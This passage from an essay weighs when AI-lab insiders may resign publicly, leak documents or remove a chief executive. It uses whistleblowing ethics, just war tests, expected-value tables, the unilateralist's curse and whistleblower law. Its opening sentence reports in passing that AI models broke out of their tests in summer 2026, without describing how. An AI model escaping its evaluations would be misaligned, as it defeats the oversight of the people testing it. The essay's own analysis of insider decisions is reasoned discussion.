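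Many people had dismissed the 2023 pause letter as alarmist. But after models broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026, many of those asking for help in slowing the race were building the technology themselves, as *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (Euronews, 2026) stressed. Six days after Coxon resigned, two more researchers from frontier labs warned that AI might wipe out humanity (Wright, *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*, 2026). One of them, Bilal Chughtai, had just left his safety job at Google DeepMind.

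This recovery helped the concern much more than it helped effective altruism, a name Wang was still using as an accusation that October. People who had warned early gained standing because some of what they feared had begun to happen, but by then the labs were larger, richer and harder to slow down.

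## When an insider should take drastic action

An insider takes drastic action by doing something hard to reverse, such as resigning in public, disclosing documents or voting to remove a chief executive. Philosophers wrote about such decisions long before anyone at an AI company had to make one, and most of them wrote about whistleblowing. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as a member of an organisation who tries to stop serious wrongdoing by reporting it to someone they have no authority to contact.

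### De George's conditions for whistleblowing

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known standard. He had in mind engineers at large companies who believe a product is unsafe. He writes, in a passage quoted in *DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006), that an engineer may go public if three conditions hold.

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The engineer has told their superiors about the concern.
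3. If the immediate superiors did not deal with it, the engineer has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes a duty only if two more conditions hold.

4. The engineer has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

Hardly anyone could meet the fifth condition as De George first worded it, and later versions are milder. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a teaching exercise about a whistleblower at Hughes Aircraft, gives his 1990 version, which requires a reasonable chance of success. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* also softens the third condition, so that whistleblowers need only use as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and their own safety.

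That change matters a lot when time is short. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) describes how Jeff Morris found that financial planners at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia were knowingly giving elderly customers harmful advice. He spent five years trying to get the bank and the regulator to act before he went to the press in 2013. His story led to a national inquiry, but the bank fired him, his family left him under the financial strain, and doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder. An AI researcher who shares Amodei's fear of a disaster within a year cannot wait five years. But the milder wording also lets an impatient person decide that the danger is too urgent for internal channels.

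The fourth condition is awkward because documents can show that a lab skipped a safety test, but not that a future model will escape control. Many of the people who have left AI companies were worried about that kind of danger.

Some drastic actions need less justification than whistleblowing. Disclosing a company's secrets breaks a promise, and Novakovic argues that even when disclosure is right, it leaves a "moral residue", such as a duty to apologise or make amends. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls leaking state secrets "political vigilantism", though she thinks a suitably constrained leak may be justified. A researcher who resigns and gives an opinion breaks no such promise, and directors who dismiss a chief executive are using their own power.

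### Should the duty depend on preventing harm?

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George's approach is fundamentally wrong because it conflicts with what we know about actual whistleblowers. He objected that the theory asks people to prevent harm when the personal sacrifice is bearable, while many whistleblowers suffer terribly. He added that many reveal lies or fraud that physically injure nobody, and that whistleblowers usually fail to prevent the harm they reveal.

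Davis tested his own theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly had argued against launching Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard, and he then told a presidential commission what had happened. He is one of the most admired whistleblowers in engineering, even though his testimony came too late to prevent the deaths.

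Davis bases the duty to disclose on complicity. People should reveal a serious wrong if their work would otherwise contribute to it. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that this duty does not depend on the consequences. This account fits AI researchers quite well, because many of those who fear the technology are building it.

Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, replies that Davis misunderstood the standard view and misread cases such as Challenger. He also argues that complicity can't explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers even when a disclosure damages a company's reputation and its workers lose their jobs. The obvious explanation is that people want someone to prevent the harm. Kline persuasively explains what the rest of us want from an insider, but Davis better explains why some insiders feel they cannot stay, even if leaving achieves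 nothing.

Whistleblowers risk dismissal, bullying or prison, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) raises the question of whether this makes whistleblowing admirable but optional. In *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, which concerns government wrongdoing, Boot argues that people deserve blame for failing to meet a real obligation to right a wrong, but that stronger moral reasons, such as the need to avoid harming others, can outweigh the obligation.

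### Last resort, proportion and a reasonable chance

Just war theory, a long tradition of argument about when a state may go to war, offers three further tests. War must be a last resort, its expected good must be in proportion to its harm, and it must have a reasonable chance of success. All three apply naturally to someone thinking of removing a chief executive.

The political theorist Michael Walzer has pointed out that nobody ever literally reaches a last resort, because there is always another meeting to hold or letter to send. A more sensible test is whether any remaining alternative has a decent chance of working in the time available.

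Requiring a reasonable chance of success seems to rule out hopeless resistance that most people admire, such as the Warsaw Ghetto uprising of 1943. A defeat can also help a cause later, as the defeat of California's vetoed AI bill did. But anyone planning something foolish could make the same argument, so an insider who relies on it should be able to say who would use the defeat and how.

The test of proportion is least reliable when the stakes are enormous. If preventing human extinction does a million units of good and a failed attempt does 40 units of harm, then a 0.004% chance of success is enough to justify acting. The same arithmetic would justify fraud, sabotage or firebombing. Just war theory avoids this conclusion by forbidding some acts, such as deliberately killing civilians, however good the cause. An insider needs similar limits, because a person who is frightened enough can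 make almost any action look proportionate.

### How likely does success have to be?

For ordinary stakes, a calculation can still be useful. Suppose success is worth 100, failure costs 40, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the chance of success, acting is worth

100p − 40(1 − p) = 140p − 40

on average. This is above zero when p is more than 40/140, or about 29%.

Now suppose the insider could prepare first, perhaps by finding allies or having a lawyer check the evidence. Preparing would raise the chance of success to 50%, but with a 20% risk of losing the opportunity to act and no other downside. Acting with a 50% chance is worth 30, so waiting to prepare is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24. Acting immediately is better only if 140p − 40 is more than 24, so p has to exceed 64/140, or about 46%. For an insider who puts the chance at 35% today, acting now is worth 9, which is better than doing nothing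 but worse than preparing first.

These results depend heavily on what happens if the chief executive discovers the plan. If the planners are then driven out, losing the chance to act is as bad as failing, and waiting is worth 24 − 8 = 16.

| Situation | Chance of success needed to act now |
|---|---|
| The only alternative is to do nothing | 29% |
| Preparation is possible, and losing the opening costs nothing else | 46% |
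| Preparation is possible, but losing the opening costs as much as failing | 40% |
| The only alternative is to do nothing, and matters will get worse by 20 | 14% |

If the risk of discovery in the third case were 50% instead of 20%, waiting would be worth −5, which is worse than doing nothing. The threshold for acting immediately would then fall back to 29%. Acting immediately can therefore be reasonable when the risk of discovery is high.

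A single figure for the harm from failure doesn't distinguish an attempt that changes nothing from one that backfires. A harm of 40 could be the average of a two-in-three chance of plain failure, with a harm of 10, and a one-in-three chance of a backfire, with a harm of 100. The figure also doesn't show who is harmed, which may include people who had no part in the decision. A failed attempt makes colleagues' own later warnings less credible, and they may never have agreed to that risk.

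The chance of success is also a guess, usually made by someone who already wants to act. A mistake in that guess can change the answer far more than any refinement of the formula. An insider who estimates 50% when the true figure is 25% expects a gain of 30 but faces an average loss of 5. Sutskever made this kind of mistake when he thought OpenAI's staff would not feel strongly about Altman's removal.

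### The unilateralist's curse

A further difficulty arises when several people could each take the same step. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose five insiders each have the power to leak a document, all of them mean well, and leaking it would be a mistake. Four of them can judge the matter correctly and the leak will still happen if the fifth gets it wrong. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is

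1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If each of 20 insiders independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to take drastic action, the chance that at least one of them does so is 88%. The outcome depends on the insider most enthusiastic about acting, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest three remedies, based on a general idea they call a principle of conformity. The insiders can share what they know and reason about it together. If they can't talk, each can allow for the curse, as a careful bidder at an auction remembers that the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Someone who is alone in wanting to act should suspect that the others have noticed something. The insiders can also defer to a rule, such as a majority vote, even when they privately disagree with the result.

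Too much conformity prevents good actions as well as bad ones. Suppose the leak would be right, but the reasons are hard to see, so each of the five has only a 40% chance of recognising them.

| How many of the five must favour acting | Chance of acting when it is a mistake | Chance of acting when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 92% |
| Two | 8% | 66% |
| Three | 1% | 32% |

Requiring one other person to agree prevents four-fifths of the mistakes and keeps most of the good actions. Requiring a majority prevents nearly all the mistakes, but the group usually fails to act when it should. When the danger of doing nothing is grave, requiring one other person to agree looks much better than requiring a majority.

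Both columns assume that the five people judge independently. At a frontier lab they may all hold shares, fear dismissal and have the same friends, in which case a colleague's silence is poor evidence that the colleague disagrees. Silence at OpenAI became even harder to interpret after the company fired three safety researchers in October 2026.

Agreement can also mislead when people rely on the same source. Requiring four directors to vote together to remove Altman gave less protection against the unilateralist's curse than it seemed to, because much of the memo they relied on came from one person, Murati. On the claims that nobody else had checked, four votes carried little more information than one.

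### Seven questions to ask beforehand

The standards above, and the failures of the past decade, suggest some questions for an insider to answer in writing before acting.

1. **What evidence can you show?** Evidence that you can't reveal may be enough to convince you, but it won't help on the day. If protecting a source rules out the best material, look for weaker material that you can publish.
2. **Which channels have you tried?** Include regulators and outside lawyers as well as managers. If you skipped one, write down whether you thought it was useless or too dangerous.
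3. **Who has committed to support you?** Private sympathy is worth little once jobs are at risk. People can make conditional promises, for instance to sign a letter only if 50 colleagues do, and leave their names with a lawyer who publishes nothing until the 50th has signed. This solves the problem in Granovetter's model, where nobody wants to go first, and it exposes nobody if the attempt falls short.
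4. **What happens the next day?** Somebody has to answer the telephone, talk to staff and run whatever the action has disrupted.
5. **Where will you and your allies stand if it fails?** Consider whether the attempt would cost you a vote, a post or access to information that restrains the lab now.
6. **Who would fill the gap?** If your replacement would be less careful, count that against leaving.
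7. **Can you or anyone else try again?** A private objection leaves later options open. A failed vote to remove a chief executive may be the last one for years.

On the fourth question, the lawyers who analysed Altman's dismissal for LegalTech News wrote that a board in crisis must think several moves ahead, like a chess player. Even an experienced director may have been through only a few dozen crises or major transactions, they wrote, whereas outside advisers deal with dozens a year. Delaware's courts also look favourably on boards that consult competent advisers. The lawyers saw few signs that OpenAI's directors had sought advice in any depth. The timing of the announcement also suggests that they hadn't. Companies often release bad news on a Friday so that it gets less coverage, but this Friday came before a quiet holiday week, when reporters had little else to write about.

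### The 2023 board, Kokotajlo and Coxon

The table uses only what each person knew, or could have found out, at the time, because it would be unfair to judge them by events they could not have foreseen.

| | OpenAI's board, 2023 | Kokotajlo, 2024 | Coxon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to show | Several first-hand examples, none published | The exit agreement itself | No documents, but others at the labs had voiced similar fears |
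| Channels tried | The board was the last internal channel | He had worked on governance inside OpenAI | The July letter, and four months at Anthropic |
| Committed allies | None among senior managers except Sutskever | None needed | None publicly known |
| Plan for the next day | An interim chief executive who had not agreed to defend the decision | Little beyond keeping his right to speak | An interview and a prepared statement |
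| Position if it failed | Loss of the seats that restrained Altman | A large personal loss | Loss of his job and unvested shares |
| Who would fill the gap | Directors more acceptable to Altman | Nobody could sign for him | Another researcher |
| Could anyone repeat it? | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

The directors had good reasons to want a different chief executive. Their mistake was to skip preparation that had almost no downside. A leak might have ended their majority and, as in the decision example, the bar for acting quickly is lower when missing the chance would be very harmful. But they could have drafted a fuller explanation without telling anyone else about the plan.

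The directors could not have predicted the exact form of the revolt, but they had reason to expect that staff and investors would have a motive to resist. The LegalTech News article's lesson is "not to confuse legal control with actual power".

The four directors who dismissed Altman also hadn't tried every milder option. They could presumably have used their four votes to appoint new directors to the empty seats, which would have made their majority safer and left them free to dismiss him later. Altman might have seen this as hostile and begun organising against them, so it wasn't obviously better. But even then, the board would have had more members who were willing to question him.

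Kokotajlo made two separate decisions. By resigning, he gave up whatever influence he had over OpenAI's planning, and the company could hire someone else to do his work. He also refused to sign the exit agreement, which no replacement could undo. If OpenAI had ignored him, he would still have been free to criticise it, and the company would have been no stronger. He could not know that a journalist would soon expose the agreement or that he would keep his shares. Given what he knew, refusing was sound for the cause but could have ruined his family's finances, so nobody could have demanded it of him.

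Coxon's critics thought he failed the test of evidence. Forlini complained that he produced no emails, screenshots or specific decisions that had gone wrong. She quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because he revealed nothing secret about their practices. By De George's standard, Coxon therefore had no duty to go public, but he was not necessarily wrong to do so, since he mainly offered an opinion about the industry's direction.

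The claim was also more limited than some of the coverage implied. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. That pressure came from competitors, and no manager at Anthropic could have removed it, so a longer search for internal remedies would probably have achieved little.

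Coxon had some reason to think people would listen. Two days earlier, according to Nolan, OpenAI's chief scientist had published a post favouring voluntary steps to slow development, along with binding rules. The summer's incidents and the opposition to data centres had probably also made the public more receptive. Coxon could not have counted on more than 100 million views, but if failure would have set the cause back by only 5 units and success would have advanced it by 100, a chance of success of about 5% was enough to justify trying.

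Forlini suggests that his lack of detail may even have helped, by making it easier for other researchers to speak without carrying the burden of proof. That may be true of a first warning, but a second one that also lacked specifics would add less.

### What the law protects

What happens to an insider if things go wrong depends partly on the law, which mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. Building a dangerous model as fast as possible is usually legal, so an insider who reports it may not be protected.

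California's SB 53 comes closest to protecting employees who report the danger itself. Since January 2026 it has protected frontier lab employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A lab may not punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

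The act does not protect employees who post on social media or talk to a journalist. It also leaves out most staff who do not work on safety, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably have had to rely on California's older, more general law, which protects reports of suspected violations to a government agency or a supervisor.

Federal protection is patchier. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. An Anthropic researcher who believed the company had misled investors about its safety tests could use it. Staff at private companies such as OpenAI can report suspected breaches of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules forbid employers from obstructing them. A 2016 law also lets employees disclose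 trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. None of these laws protects an employee who reports a project that is dangerous but legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report certain AI dangers and security weaknesses, even if no law had been broken.

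European law is broader in some respects. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is more permissive than De George's third condition, because it lets workers go to a public authority without first complaining to their employer. If an employer treats a worker badly after a report, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. These protections have covered workers who report breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through an encrypted channel since November 2025.

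The directive also protects people who tell the public in certain circumstances, for example if they first went to the authorities, who took no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if they reasonably believe there may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. But the worker must be reporting a breach of EU law, and national courts in Europe can do little for someone whose employer is in San Francisco.

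A safety researcher in California may have strong legal protection for taking a document to the attorney general but very little for giving it to a newspaper. That is a good reason to see a lawyer before choosing whom to tell.

### Excuses and rules

Weighing chances this way gives a frightened or ambitious person many ways to justify doing nothing. An insider can always lower the estimated chance of success, find another internal channel or decide to prepare a little longer, and such reasoning is even more attractive when the insider has shares that will become available in six months. In the decision example, the option to prepare raised the threshold for acting from 29% to 46%, and after each round of preparation the insider can decide to do another. Hirschman saw the same habit in officials who kept postponing their resignations.

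An insider who longs to make a dramatic exit can also find excuses for it, by exaggerating the danger or counting the publicity as a success.

An insider could instead choose rules before the pressure arrives. A researcher might resolve never to sign an agreement that forbids criticism, never to mislead the public about a risk, and to resign if the lab releases a model that has failed its own safety tests. Davis's idea of complicity supports such rules because it concerns what people's own work contributes to, so they don't have to predict whether protest will succeed. The political philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola offer another justification. As Jing summarises their view, people in an organisation hold connected roles, and reporting wrongdoing is part of doing one's own role properly. On this view, a director who questions a chief executive's false statement is doing routine work, which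 doesn't need to be justified as heroism.

Jing objects that this view relies on organisations that are already fairly open and willing to correct themselves. The complicity view has a different weakness, because following it can make the danger worse. This would happen if the head of a safety team resigned to keep a clear conscience and the lab released its next model sooner as a result.

People can also rewrite their own rules, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause. They are more likely to keep a rule if somebody else knows about it, so the researcher could give a dated copy to a colleague or a lawyer and agree to explain any exception to them. The best rules are also narrow enough that their author will recognise when they apply. "Resign if the company releases a model that failed its own tests" leaves much less room for argument than "resign if the company becomes irresponsible".

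Rules seem most useful for deciding what never to do and when to stop waiting, while calculation seems most useful for choosing among the remaining actions. OpenAI's old board could have adopted a rule requiring an outside lawyer to investigate any false statement to directors about a safety review. Altman's allies might have voted the proposal down while they still had enough votes. If it had passed, the directors could have started checking the facts as soon as Toner discovered that Altman had misstated the safety committee's approvals, and they would have had a tested case to show the staff when they needed one.
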